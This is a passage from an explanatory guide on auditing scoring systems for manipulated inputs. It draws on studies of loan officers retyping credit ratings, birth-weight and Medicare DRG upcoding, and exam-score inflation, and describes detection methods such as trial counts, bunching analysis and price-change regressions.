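Officers ran an average of 1.83 trials per application, and at least half of the applications had only one. Some retyping is normal in any office, so the average isn't very informative. The auditor needs to know whether operators retype more when the first answer is a refusal.

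To detect hidden overrides, the auditor should group cases by their *first* score rather than their final one, because a successful re-entry moves a case out of its original group. Until the end of 2008, the bank's cut-off was 14. Applications first rated 14, which passed, averaged 2.09 trials, while those first rated 15, which failed, averaged 3.23. Applicants one notch apart should be fairly similar, so the difficulty of the cases probably doesn't explain a jump of more than one trial.

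The jump does not prove that officers entered false figures, because an honest officer may check rejected applications for typing errors but not approved ones.

### Seeing whether the jump moves with the cut-off

Perhaps applicants with a rating of 15 had something else in common, such as missing paperwork. An auditor can test this if the cut-off has changed. On January 1, 2009, the bank tightened its cut-off from 14 to 11 because its managers were worried about the economy. It did not change the rating system or the officers' sales targets, so officers had to meet those targets with fewer eligible customers.

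| First rating | Average trials when the cut-off was 14 | Average trials when the cut-off was 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 13 | 2.04 | 2.68 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |
| 16 | 2.96 | 2.64 |

When the cut-off changed, the jump moved with it, to between 11 and 12. Officers ran an average of 1.93 trials for applicants with a first rating of 12 when that was a pass, and 2.76 when it was a fail. For ratings from 1 to 10, the averages hardly changed.

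Officers also made fewer attempts for applicants with a rating of 15, who were now four notches from passing instead of one. This is consistent with officers trying to get cases through and giving up on those far from passing. It doesn't quite rule out honest checking, because an officer might not bother to look for a typing error that couldn't change the result.

When Berg and colleagues also adjusted for the applicant's rating, age and income, the loan size and the officer's past habits, applications that failed the first trial still had about 30% more trials. Officers tried harder on larger loans, which paid them more.

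An organisation that has never moved its cut-off may be able to compare two products or regions that have different cut-offs. If the jump in trials occurs at each product's cut-off, such as 60 for car loans and 65 for credit cards, the cut-off is the likely cause.

### Comparing inputs that are easy and hard to change

The bank's rating combined five scores. Officers had little control over four of them: an outside credit agency's score and the scores for personal details such as age and sex, account history, and earlier loans. The fifth was a financial score based on the customer's income, costs, assets and debts. If officers were retyping figures to get cases approved, the financial score should have risen between the first and last trials while the others stayed the same.

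When an application failed its first trial, its financial score rose by an average of 0.19 between the first and last trials, compared with 0.03 when it passed. None of the other four scores showed a clear difference between the two groups. The average ratio of assets to debts rose from 41% to 58% among applications that failed at first, and from 185% to 193% among those that passed.

Comparing existing customers with new ones is another check. Existing customers' account history counted towards their rating, so the officer's entries affected the rating less, and officers ran fewer trials for them.

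About 35,400 applications failed their first trial, and about 5,600 of those (15.8%) had passed by the last one. This is only a rough guide to the number of hidden overrides, which could be lower because the 5,600 include honest corrections, or higher because they leave out any application that an officer shaped before the first trial.

An auditor should look at entries that require proof separately from those that don't. At this bank, an officer who added income or assets would need documents to support them, but could lower debts or costs by ignoring some of them. Loans were more likely to default if the officer had lowered debts or costs between trials. Raising income or assets made no clear difference.

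### Telling correction from manipulation

Later outcomes can help separate honest corrections from manipulation. Suppose two loans are both rated 11, one on the first trial and the other on the fourth. If the officer was correcting mistakes, the second loan's rating should be at least as accurate as the first's, and the two loans should be about equally likely to default. If the officer was manipulating the figures, the second loan is riskier than its rating indicates and should be more likely to default.

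The bank made 116,969 of the loans, and Berg and colleagues checked which of them defaulted within 12 months.

| Final rating | Cut-off at the time | Default rate, one or two trials | Default rate, more than two trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 14 | 4.75% | 5.83% |
| 14 | 14 | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| 10 | 11 | 3.91% | 4.31% |
| 11 | 11 | 7.83% | 10.11% |

The clear differences are at the cut-off. Loans rated 11 are the best evidence because they appear in both periods. When 11 was a comfortable pass, loans with many trials defaulted slightly more often, but the difference could easily have been chance. When 11 became the cut-off, the gap grew to 2.3 percentage points, which would happen by chance about once in 10,000 times.

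Analysts need to compare loans with the same final rating, because weaker applications attract more trials and also default more often. Across all ratings before 2009, 3.33% of loans with more than two trials defaulted, compared with 2.16% of the rest, but that gap would exist even if every officer were honest.

A smaller version of this problem remains within a single rating. Each rating covers a range of risk, and a loan that barely passes the cut-off is at the riskier end of its range. After 2009, default rates roughly doubled between ratings 10 and 11, so a loan's position within rating 11 might explain part of the 2.3-point gap. Position within a rating is a poor explanation for the five-point gap before 2009, because ratings 13 and 14 then had similar default rates among loans with only one or two trials.

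Other results point to manipulation. An applicant's first rating helped predict default, but the change between the first and last ratings did not. A genuine correction should have added information. Loans also defaulted more often when the officer had spent less time on each trial, which makes sense if quick changes involved less checking. With the rating and other characteristics held equal, going from one trial to 2.63 (one standard deviation more) raised the default rate by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, compared with an average default rate of 2.49%.

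The trial counts and default rates above come from the 2013 working paper. In the published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (*Review of Finance*, 2020), Berg, Puri and Rocholl reached the same conclusion using "almost a quarter million" applications. They estimated that the officers' incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. They also found that manipulation was widespread among officers, and that those with poor sales manipulated more towards the end of the year. An auditor who looks only for a few rogue operators could therefore miss most of the manipulation, and should also check whether trials increase before target deadlines.

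An auditor can use outcomes to check whether the changed entries made the ratings less accurate, but not to determine why the operator changed them. If officers falsified figures only for reliable customers, the default rate would not rise, and the auditor might conclude that they had been correcting mistakes. An officer who always picks the most favourable defensible figure may raise the default rate without entering a false figure.

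The bank's data also can't show whether its officers were good at choosing whom to help. That would require knowing how often the other rejected applicants would have defaulted, and they never got loans.

### Looking for bunching when only final scores survive

If a system keeps only the last trial, the auditor has only the final scores to examine. When operators change inputs to get cases over the cut-off, too few scores fall just below it and too many fall at or just above it. Economists call this pattern *bunching*. The numbers below are invented for a bank that approves applications with a score of at least 60.

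| Final score | Applications expected | Applications found | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–53 | 360 | 356 | −4 |
| 54–56 | 380 | 383 | +3 |
| 57–59 | 400 | 290 | −110 |
| 60–62 | 420 | 529 | +109 |
| 63–65 | 440 | 442 | +2 |

The auditor expected 400 applications just short of the cut-off and found 290. The missing 110 are 27.5% of the expected number, and a surplus of about the same size just past the cut-off suggests that officers moved them there. Without that surplus, the shortfall might have meant that officers were withdrawing applications that were about to fail.

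The expected-numbers column is the weak point, since nobody observes how many applications would have landed in each band without manipulation. The auditor usually estimates these numbers by fitting a smooth curve to the counts further from the cut-off and extending it to the bands near the cut-off. The auditor can also use scores from before the cut-off existed.

The same percentage shortfall is much weaker evidence in a small sample. When 400 applications are expected, chance typically moves the count by about 20, so a shortfall of 110 is far too large to be luck. But if a single branch is expected to have 40 applications and has 29, about one honest branch in 20 would have a shortfall at least that large.

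#### Birth weights in German hospitals

German hospitals show how strong bunching can become when an input is easy to change and hard to check. Since 2003, their payment for treating a newborn has depended partly on birth weight, with eight thresholds between 600 and 2,500 grams and higher payments for lighter babies. In 2010, the average payment was 27,205 euros for a surviving baby of 1,250 to 1,499 grams and 13,848 euros for one of 1,500 to 1,999 grams, so recording 1,490 grams instead of 1,510 was worth about 13,400 euros. Babies usually lose about a tenth of their weight in the first few days, so the recorded birth weight is almost impossible to check later.

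Jürges and Köberlein (2015), in *What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology?*, examined the recorded weights of about ten million babies born between 1996 and 2010. In 2008, hospitals recorded 742 babies at 1,480 to 1,499 grams and only 65 at 1,500 to 1,519 grams. If the true weights of these 807 babies were split evenly between the two ranges, with about 404 in each, then staff moved about 84% of the heavier babies below 1,500 grams. This estimate is approximate because some of the babies recorded below 1,500 grams may have weighed more than 1,519 grams.

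For a better estimate, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the number of births at each weight and counted the surplus in the 30 grams below each threshold. They found 12,133 upcoded newborns between 2003 and 2010, worth about 114 million euros to the hospitals. The annual number rose from 562 in 2003, when joining the payment system was still voluntary, to 2,012 in 2010.

The size of the surplus depends somewhat on the width of the range counted below each threshold. A 10-gram range gives 6,970 babies, while ranges of 20, 30 and 40 grams all give about 12,000. At 50 grams the total rises to 15,086, probably because the range then includes another round number, such as 1,450. An auditor should try several widths and be wary of a result that appears at only one.

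Round numbers cause trouble for the whole method. Midwives often round weights, so many babies are recorded at exactly 1,500 grams, which counts as above the threshold and can hide some of the upcoding. Scales and record-keeping also improved over the period, and the share of weights at exact multiples of 100 grams fell from 17.2% to 12.8%. That alone would have shifted some babies below the thresholds. Jürges and Köberlein corrected for rounding and ran two further checks:

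- They looked at 700, 1,100, 1,300 and 1,700 grams, where the payment doesn't change. About 40% of the babies near each of these weights were below it, both before and after 2003. Near 1,000, 1,250 and 1,500 grams, the share below the threshold reached 80 to 90%.
- They looked at stillborn babies, whose weight doesn't affect the payment. The new system had no visible effect on their recorded weights.

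Together, these checks make it very hard to attribute the surplus to better scales. But a small surplus below 1,000 and 1,500 grams already existed before 2003, while hospitals still received a daily rate. Jürges and Köberlein suggest that a hospital may have wanted to report more very small babies or better survival among them. Bunching at a cut-off can therefore have more than one cause, so an auditor who has older data should measure how much the bunching grew.

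Money didn't fully determine which thresholds staff exploited. In 2010, recording a surviving baby's weight as below 875 grams was worth about 17,600 euros, more than at the 1,500-gram threshold. Yet over the eight years staff upcoded only about 114 babies at 875 grams, compared with 3,908 at 1,500. Fewer babies are that small, but the share recorded below 875 grams also barely changed after 2003. Jürges and Köberlein think 875 may be hard to remember. If so, a lack of bunching at an obscure cut-off may only mean that operators don't know where it is.

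The length of the pregnancy gives some evidence of which babies staff chose to upcode, because it doesn't affect the payment and nobody has a reason to change it. If staff had upcoded babies at random, those just below a threshold would have been slightly more mature than expected for their recorded weight, because some were really heavier. But at several thresholds they were two to four days less mature than the babies just above. Staff seem to have chosen babies who would need longer and more expensive care. They were less likely, though, to upcode babies in critical condition at birth, at least up to 1,500 grams. A hospital receives the same small payment for any baby who dies within four days, whatever the recorded weight.

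This makes the motive harder to judge, because a hospital seeking only profit would not favour the less mature babies, whose care it has to pay for either way. Jürges and Köberlein suggest that doctors and midwives find it easier to justify a false weight when the standard payment wouldn't cover the baby's treatment.

#### Quicker checks, and a test by removing the opportunity

An auditor can get a first impression of a spike at a target without fitting a curve. In *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019) studied four hospitals that were supposed to move 95% of patients out of the emergency department within six hours. They divided the waiting times of admitted patients into 15-minute bands. To measure the spike, they took the percentage of patients in the last band before six hours and subtracted the average of the percentages in the bands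 on either side. If the last band has 9% of patients and its neighbours have 4% and 2%, the spike is 6 points high. In 2009, only one hospital had a noticeable spike. By 2012, three had spikes of about 4 points and the fourth had one of over 8.

They also looked at the last digit of the recorded times. Among patients with a stay of 360 to 369 minutes, about 10% should have had exactly 360, the last minute that met the target. At one hospital, the share reached 24% in 2011. This is better evidence of false entries than the spike, because staff could also create a spike by actually moving patients out of the department just before the deadline, as some did by sending them to short-stay units.

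The most convincing way to confirm that operators are changing an input is to take away their ability to do so and see whether the bunching disappears. Researchers have found bunching in Colombia's poverty score and in New York's high-school exams. New York teachers used to grade the exams of students at their own school, with important pass marks at 55 and 65. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, by Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, estimated that between 2004 and 2010 teachers inflated more than 40% of the core-subject scores that would have fallen just short. In 2011, the state told schools to stop re-scoring exams that had narrowly failed, and manipulation fell by about 80%. In 2012, it had teachers from other schools do the grading, and the manipulation disappeared.

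Dee and colleagues first had to rule out some innocent causes of bunching. The formula that converts points into a final score makes some scores impossible and others more common, so they used the conversion charts to allow for this. They also counted only each student's first attempt, because students who narrowly fail may retake the exam until they pass. An auditor of a loan system would similarly need to allow for scoring rules and for customers who reapply.

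Their comparison of students also shows why it is risky to blame particular operators or suspect bias too soon. Teachers inflated the scores of Black and Hispanic students more often because more of those students scored near a pass mark. Among students near a pass mark, the gap largely disappeared. Schools did differ, however. Teachers inflated 24% of marginal scores at a school near the bottom of the range and almost 60% at one near the top.

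The New York case also shows that later outcomes can be ambiguous. Inflating a student's score raised the chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10. Passing the exam changes what happens to the student next, so good results afterwards don't prove that the student deserved to pass. This is less of a problem with loan defaults when both groups of borrowers got a loan.

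### What gets past these tests

Honest correction alone can produce bunching. Suppose typing errors wrongly put 50 applications just short of the cut-off and another 50 just past it. If officers recheck only the rejected applications, they will correct the first 50 and miss the second. The final scores will have too few cases just short of the cut-off and too many just past it, although nobody falsified an entry. To measure this effect, an auditor could recheck some of the cases that narrowly passed and see how many contain errors in the applicant's favour.

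Manipulation far from a cut-off is harder to detect. An officer who understates everyone's living costs by 10% shifts the whole distribution of scores without necessarily leaving a gap in it. Operators are especially likely to do this if every extra point earns them a reward. Jürges and Köberlein considered replacing Germany's weight thresholds with a payment that changes gradually. They pointed out that staff would then gain a little from understating the weight of any baby, and that nobody knows whether there would be less manipulation in total. The change would also remove the bunching at the thresholds that made the manipulation detectable.

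Trial counts can't detect an operator who changes the inputs before the first submission, and officers who know the system well may need only one attempt. At the European bank, officers who had run more trials in the previous three months made loans that defaulted more often, even after adjusting for the number of trials on each loan. Berg and colleagues suggest that experience made these officers better at getting the rating they wanted. A fall in the number of trials could therefore mean that operators have learned where the cut-off is.

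The researchers looked for bunching in the first ratings and found none. They argue that officers had no reason to shape the first entry because the officers believed the bank deleted it. But the test wasn't very sensitive. Even after 2009, when there were more data, it couldn't rule out a drop of about a fifth in the number of applications from one side of the cut-off to the other.

When the cut-off moved from 14 to 11, the number of applications with a first rating of 12 fell from 63 to 58 for every 100 with an 11, and the number with a 14 fell from about 32 to 25. It is more likely that weaker applicants stopped applying, or that officers stopped entering them, than that officers were nudging 12s up to 11 before the first trial. The 14s fell more than the 12s, even though they would have been harder to nudge across the cut-off.

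The bank's data was so useful partly because its officers didn't know about the log. If an organisation announces that it records every trial, operators have a reason to work out their figures on paper first. Requiring a second person to approve each case may have a similar effect. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, found that internal control led loan officers to propose inflated credit ratings for small businesses.

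An auditor can catch shaping on the first entry only by comparing the entry with another record of the same facts. *Impact of Clinical Decision Support on Radiography for Acute Ankle Injuries* describes a trial of software that advised clinicians on whether an ankle injury needed an X-ray. The researchers worried that clinicians would enter false findings to avoid tedious warnings, so one of them compared the entries with the clinical notes for 158 randomly chosen visits. This check works even if the clinician submitted the case only once, unless they also falsified the notes.

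## Estimating upcoding from changes in hospital prices

An auditor can test whether the operators' stake in the output affects the inputs, even without a log of trials or a second record of the facts. If the inputs describe only the cases, they shouldn't change when an output becomes more valuable. The auditor therefore looks for a change in an output's value that is unrelated to the cases, then checks whether the recorded inputs change with it. This works even if operators shape every entry before the first submission, and it doesn't require scores to bunch at a cut-off.

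Medicare changes its hospital prices every year, but most of these changes are unsuitable for estimating upcoding. Medicare bases the prices on what hospitals have spent, so if pneumonia patients become sicker, hospitals may record more complications just as the price of complicated pneumonia goes up. Hospitals would seem to be recording more complications because of the higher price, when sicker patients had caused both increases.

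### What hospitals did when prices changed in 1988

Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, found a large price change with a different cause. Medicare sorted many diagnoses into pairs of DRGs, one better paid than the other. Until 1988, the better-paid DRG for an irregular heartbeat, for example, covered patients who had a complication or were at least 70 years old, and the lower-paid one covered younger patients without complications. Analysts found that patients without complications cost about the same to treat at any age, so in 1988 Medicare dropped the age rule and recalculated the prices. On average, prices rose 11% for the better-paid DRGs and fell 6% for the lower-paid ones, according to NBER's summary of the study, *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011).

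The new prices affected 43% of Medicare admissions, although patients had not become sicker. They also gave hospitals a new reason to look for complications in older patients. Before 1988, a 75-year-old with an irregular heartbeat went into the top payment group even without a recorded complication, but after the change the hospital had to record one to get the higher payment.

Dafny compared diagnoses by how much their *spread*, the price difference between the top and bottom groups, had grown. If hospitals were choosing codes to get paid more, the share of patients in the top group should have risen most for the diagnoses whose spread grew most.

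| Diagnosis | Spread before | Spread after | Share in top group before | Share in top group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% | 53% |

The share rose by 7 percentage points for A and 3 for B. B's rise could reflect older patients or better record-keeping everywhere, so the investigator attributes only the remaining 4 points of A's rise to the spread. A's spread grew by 0.2 in DRG weight, so the response is 4 / 0.2 = 20 percentage points for each increase of 1 in DRG weight.

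With many diagnoses and hospitals, a regression makes the same comparison. Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin (2016), in *How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?*, a working paper they revised in 2022, use an equation of this kind. In words:

share in the top group = response × spread + usual share for that hospital and diagnosis + general level in that quarter + effect of the hospital's characteristics + unexplained remainder

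In symbols:

*T*(*j*, *d*, *t*) / *N*(*j*, *d*, *t*) = *γ* × Spread(*d*, *t*) + *a*(*j*, *d*) + *b*(*t*) + *δX*(*j*, *t*) + *ε*(*j*, *d*, *t*)

Hospital *j* treats *N* patients with diagnosis *d* in quarter *t* and puts *T* of them in the top group. The term *a* accounts for anything constant about a hospital's patients with that diagnosis, such as frailty among a heart clinic's patients. The term *b* accounts for anything that changes everywhere at once. *X* contains characteristics such as the number of beds, and *δ* measures their effects. With these accounted for, *γ* measures whether the share of patients in the top group rises more for diagnoses whose spread rises more.

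The estimate of *γ* will be wrong if something else changes for the same diagnoses at the same time. A new treatment might attract sicker patients, or Medicare might check a diagnosis more strictly once it becomes expensive. The 1988 change also moved older patients between groups regardless of how hospitals coded them. An investigator could avoid this problem by using only patients under 70, who needed a complication to enter the top group both before and after the change.

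The measure of a hospital's stake needs similar care, because upcoding can affect it too. In *Regulated Revenues and Hospital Behavior*, Gross, Sacarny and colleagues (2021) studied Medicare's introduction of its current severity levels. They predicted how each hospital's payments would change by applying the new payment rules to patients from before the reform. Hospitals had coded those patients under the old rules, so upcoding in response to the new ones couldn't affect the prediction.

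Dafny found that hospitals moved patients into the top groups after 1988, and moved more of them where the spread had grown more. In the working paper, Dafny estimated that hospitals gained $330 million to $425 million a year. For-profit hospitals responded especially strongly. Gowrisankaran and colleagues recount one of Dafny's interviews, with a medical resident whom coding staff had asked to change a diagnosis from urinary tract infection to septicemia, a dangerous blood infection. The staff explained that the hospital needed the money to treat uninsured patients.

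Higher prices might also have led hospitals to admit sicker patients or treat them more intensively, in which case the new codes could have been accurate. Dafny found that hospitals didn't admit more patients with the better-paid diagnoses. Except for elective diagnoses, the cost of care, length of stay, number of operations and days in intensive care also barely changed. Sicker patients would normally have needed more care, so this is good evidence that the codes changed more than the patients did. The new codes weren't necessarily false, though, because a hospital could start recording a complication its patients had always had without treating them differently.

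### Does it matter who owns the hospital?

In *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, the working paper for their 2004 article, Silverman and Skinner looked at two diagnoses that doctors often find hard to tell apart. Medicare paid about $2,000 more for a "respiratory infection" than for pneumonia. Between 1989 and 1996, the most expensive DRG's share of all these cases rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that remained not-for-profit, 23 points at those that remained for-profit, and 37 points at those that converted to for-profit status.

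The patients at these hospitals may have differed, and a hospital that converts may change in many ways at once. But it seems unlikely that lung infections became so much more severe in seven years mainly at hospitals with new owners. The share also fell considerably after 1996, when hospitals faced lawsuits and bad publicity, which would not have made patients' infections less severe.

Not-for-profit hospitals surrounded by for-profit ones were almost as likely to upcode as their neighbours, so ownership didn't fully explain upcoding. Gowrisankaran and colleagues later found no clear difference between for-profit and other hospitals in how coding responded to the spread from 2005 to 2007. An auditor who checked only for-profit hospitals could therefore miss a lot of upcoding.

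### Estimating what coding would have been without a change in habits

Price changes as useful as the one in 1988 are rare. Another approach is to estimate how a hospital would have coded this year's patients if its coding habits had not changed. *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges* (Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to about 38 million hospital stays in Florida, Kentucky, New York, Washington State and Wisconsin. The data cover all patients, including those with private insurance.

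For each diagnosis, they used stays from 2011 to fit a model that predicted whether a patient would be in the top severity group. The model used the patient's age, sex, race, insurer, earlier illnesses, length of stay and hospital. They then applied the 2011 model to later patients. If a 2019 patient resembled 2011 patients who had a 30% chance of being in the top group, that patient added 0.3 to the predicted number of top-group patients. The estimated increase in upcoding is the actual number minus the predicted number.

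Between 2011 and 2019, discharges in the top groups rose from 17.2 to 24.2 per 1,000 residents, an increase of 41%. The model predicted 19.4, an increase of 13%. Changes in patients and hospitals therefore explained about a third of the growth, and the other two-thirds may have come from changes in coding.

The definition of upcoding here includes even coding that became more accurate. The estimate also depends on how well the model measures patients' health, and the likely errors could make it too high or too low.

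| Possible problem | Effect on the estimate of upcoding |
|---|---|
| Patients became sicker in ways that billing data don't show | Too high |
| Better treatment let severely ill patients go home sooner, so they looked healthier to the model | Too high |
| Hospitals also recorded earlier illnesses more fully, so patients looked sicker to the model | Too low |
| Hospitals began coding more aggressively when they switched to a new set of diagnosis codes | Too low |
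| Some upcoding already existed in 2011 | Leaves it out |

Crespin and colleagues call their result an upper bound because of the first problem. They tested the second by letting the effect of length of stay vary with a hospital's technology and quality, which made little difference. The third is probably small, because their index of earlier illnesses overlaps little with the complications that put a patient in a top group. The fourth arises because hospitals adopted new codes in late 2015 that aren't comparable with the old ones, so they had to fit a new model to 2016 and assume that the rate of upcoding had stayed the same since 2015.

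They estimated that the additional upcoding cost $14.6 billion in 2019, including $5.8 billion for private insurers and $4.6 billion for Medicare. They assumed that each upcoded patient had moved up by one severity group, which raised average DRG weights by 1.7%, and applied that increase to national spending. The dollar figure is less certain than the patient counts because it relies on five states being representative of the country, and additional upcoding in those states ranged from 3.6% of discharges in New York to 14.5% in Washington State.

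Between 2016 and 2019, the share of simple pneumonia patients with a code for acute respiratory failure with low oxygen, which puts them in the top group, rose from 9.0% to 16.7%. Over the same period, the share of heart failure patients with one code for a sudden worsening of one type of the disease rose from 2.7% to 20.6%. Federal guidance issued for 2017 told hospitals how to specify the type, which is a more innocent explanation than upcoding for the heart failure increase.

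Crespin and colleagues also cite an estimate that Medicare's checks detected about $650 million a year in fraudulent hospital upcoding. They infer that fraud makes up a minority of the total. This is plausible, although a coder who always picks the most profitable defensible diagnosis would pass most checks.

### Inflated bills or fuller coding

The extra diagnoses may also have been true ones that coders used to skip because documenting them took too much work. Even if a patient has diabetes, the coder has to leave it off the bill unless the record contains a suitable blood test or an earlier diagnosis. Someone has to find that evidence or ask the doctor for it, and a higher payment makes the effort worthwhile.

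This would produce everything Dafny found. Recorded complications would increase most where the spread grew most. Care wouldn't change, because the patients would be the same. For-profit hospitals would respond more strongly because they watch revenue more closely. An auditor who treated the increase as manipulation would then punish hospitals for correcting their records.

Gowrisankaran and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. In a 2019 version of their paper, they define *bill inflation* as coding that a sufficiently thorough audit would reverse. *Costly coding* means that hospitals leave out true diagnoses because documenting them takes too much effort. They used Medicare claims from 2005 to 2009. Medicare made coding harder in October 2007. Before then, a chronic disease was often enough to put a patient in a top group. Afterward, hospitals generally had to document a new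 acute illness or a sudden worsening of the chronic one. Of the patients admitted in 2006, 77.7% had a qualifying condition under the old rules, but 40.3% would have had one under the new rules.

They began with the spread equation. Before the reform, *γ* was 0.63, so adding a full unit to the spread, worth roughly $6,300, raised the share of patients in the top group by about 0.6 percentage points. The response was statistically clear but very small, perhaps partly because about three-quarters of these patients were already in the top group. After the reform, the estimate was −2.9 and only marginally significant. Neither explanation predicts that hospitals would record fewer complications when the pay for them rises, so the safest reading is that the response to price had disappeared. (This test relied on Medicare's ordinary annual price revisions, which partly reflect hospitals' own costs,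 so it is less convincing than Dafny's.)

Both explanations predict a positive *γ*, so finding one can't distinguish between them. Gowrisankaran and colleagues therefore looked for something that changes how much effort coding takes, and chose electronic medical records. These systems carry old diagnoses forward and prompt doctors for the details that a bill requires. These features should have become more useful once Medicare demanded more detail. The researchers compared 1,522 hospitals that had adopted such systems by 2006 with 256 that still had none at the end of 2009.

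Before the reform, the share of patients in top groups followed almost the same path at hospitals with and without electronic records. Afterwards it fell sharply at both, but about 2 percentage points less at hospitals with electronic records. The distance patients travelled and the number of procedures they had didn't jump similarly, so a sudden change in patients probably wasn't responsible.

Software that makes honest coding easier can also make upcoding easier. A doctor can copy a diagnosis from one day's notes to the next with a click, whether or not the patient still has it. To rule out upcoding, the researchers needed a case in which more complete coding would cost the hospital money.

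In October 2008, Medicare stopped paying extra for certain preventable complications that patients acquired in the hospital, such as an infection from a urinary catheter. Hospitals had to record whether the patient already had each condition on admission. A hospital that used its software to inflate bills would mark more of these conditions as already present, while one that used it to keep better records would report more that were acquired in the hospital.

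Reports of these complications rose at hospitals with electronic records, relative to the other hospitals, by 16 to 34% of the average rate. The increase began one quarter before the penalty, so it wasn't simply a reaction to the penalty.

The researchers also compared medical and surgical patients. After the 2007 reform, having electronic records raised the share of medical patients in top groups by 2.7 percentage points and lowered the share of surgical patients by 1.9 points. They argue that the software saves effort only for physicians, because they work with it all day and surgeons don't. But Anthun and colleagues found a similar split in how Norwegian hospitals responded to prices, and suggested that hospitals have fewer opportunities for tactical coding with surgical patients. The split is therefore weak evidence for either explanation.

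Gowrisankaran and colleagues conclude that the effort of coding mattered more than inflated coding after 2007. They estimate that Medicare would pay an extra $1.03 billion a year if every hospital coded like the early adopters. Their best evidence comes from hospital-acquired complications, but these are an unusual input. Hospitals reported them for only about one discharge in 400, and falsely claiming that an infection was already present could lead to an audit or a lawsuit. A hospital might report these complications honestly and still exaggerate its pneumonia cases. The comparison also can't detect inflated coding that is equally common at hospitals with and without electronic records.

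Someone running a classifier would respond to the two explanations in opposite ways. Stricter audits reduce false entries, but they also make true ones more work to document. If operators leave out facts because entering them takes too long, better software or a shorter form would improve accuracy more.

### Where hospitals hardly responded

Norwegian hospitals barely reacted to price changes. Anthun and colleagues separated the average spread for each pair of DRGs from its yearly changes. Across pairs, a spread one DRG point larger was associated with a share of complicated patients 14.2 percentage points higher. Within a pair over time, a one-point increase in spread was associated with a rise of only 0.4 percentage points, and the true figure could easily have been zero. The American estimate of 0.63 from before the 2007 reform is well within the Norwegian estimate's margin of error, so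 the two countries may not have differed much.

The comparison between pairs is less reliable, because conditions with a large spread may also have different kinds of patients from those with a small spread. The comparison over time avoids this problem, but a pair's spread typically moved by less than 0.1 of a point from its average. That is worth perhaps 300 euros per patient, and a hospital may not retrain its coders every year for that amount.

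A small *γ* also doesn't show that the hospitals weren't upcoding. The share of complicated patients rose by 2.9 percentage points a year from 1999 to 2001, then by another 10 points when the state took over the hospitals in 2002. If a hospital teaches its coders to look for every possible complication, the share rises for all diagnoses, regardless of which ones became more profitable that year, and the regression treats the increase as part of the general trend. A price-change study can therefore detect operators who respond to a particular price, but it misses a habit of favourable coding that affects every case.

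When France introduced severity levels in 2009, its health statistics agency also ran older hospital stays through the new grouping software. This let Milcent compare stays from before and after the change under the same rules, so any difference had to come from what hospitals entered. The chance that a hospital would code a patient as non-severe fell by only about 2.1%. For-profit hospitals responded most and public non-research hospitals least.

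Even this small change moved money between hospitals. France sets the total hospital budget in advance, so when hospitals record greater severity, the payment for each unit of recorded activity falls. Public non-research hospitals lost income to for-profit ones. So the average response can look harmless even when the operators who respond least lose money.

### Using the method on another classifier

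A bank can run the same test with a sales bonus in place of a hospital price. Suppose it doubles the bonus for car loans in March and leaves the bonus for home-improvement loans alone. Over the next three months, the average living costs that officers enter fall by 60 euros for car loans and by 10 for home-improvement loans. The 50-euro difference is the bank's first estimate of how much doubling the bonus lowered the entries. The bank should include rejected applications in these averages, because approved ones are a selected group.

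The bank then needs a version of Dafny's check for real changes, because a larger bonus may have led officers to seek out better-off customers. Those customers would also have better scores from an outside credit agency, and officers can't edit those scores. If the scores haven't changed, the change in the entries is probably larger than any real change in the applicants.

The officers may still have become more careful. The example of hospital-acquired infections suggests checking facts that count against approval. More careful officers should find more forgotten debts as well as more overstated costs. If nearly all the corrections help the applicant, greater care is a poor explanation, and the bank should compare a sample of the entries with bank statements.

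Where operators earn no bonus, the organisation can move the cut-off instead. The European bank's change from 14 to 11 was informative, but the weak economy that prompted it could also have affected applicants. A bank can separate the two effects by first introducing a new cut-off in randomly chosen branches and comparing their entries with those of the other branches. It can also apply the new cut-off to last year's applications to find which officers had the most approvals that would become refusals. Those officers have the most to gain from editing, so their entries should shift the most.

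Deliberately raising the stakes would encourage false entries in real people's cases, so it is better to lower a bonus or use changes that happen anyway. Such changes are common in child-welfare agencies. For example, staff at the Wisconsin agency lowered children's scores when residential centres were full. Whether a centre has a free bed in a given week is unrelated to how much help a particular child needs, so an auditor could compare the scores caseworkers entered in weeks with and without vacancies.

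## Estimating coding intensity by comparing how similar patients are coded

If bonuses, prices and cut-offs haven't changed, an auditor can compare operators who have different stakes in the output. Suppose a bank pays some loan officers a bonus for each loan and others a fixed salary. If it assigns applicants to them at random, the two groups of applicants should have about the same living costs. If the officers on bonuses enter average living costs of 1,180 euros and the salaried officers enter 1,260, the bonus probably explains most of the 80-euro gap.

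Few organisations assign cases to operators at random. When people choose who records their details, operators' records may differ because the operators record differently or because the people are different. Economists have tried to separate these two explanations in Medicare, where many patients have chosen a private insurer that earns more when it reports more diagnoses.

### Why private Medicare plans look for more diagnoses

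People in Medicare can stay in the traditional programme, which pays doctors and hospitals for the care they provide, or join a private *Medicare Advantage* plan, which receives a fixed payment for each member and must cover that member's care. In 2025, 55% of eligible people were in a private plan, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

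If Medicare paid the same amount for everyone, plans would profit by attracting healthy people and avoiding sick ones. To prevent this, Medicare pays plans more for members whose records show them to be sicker, which is called *risk adjustment*. It gives each member a *risk score* by adding up weights for age, sex and the diagnoses recorded in the previous year. A person with average expected costs scores 1.0, and Medicare pays the plan 20% more for someone who scores 1.2.

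A single diagnosis can raise a plan's payment by thousands of dollars. In an example from MedPAC, a plan received $8,010 in 2022 for an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes, or $11,630 if it also reported vascular disease.

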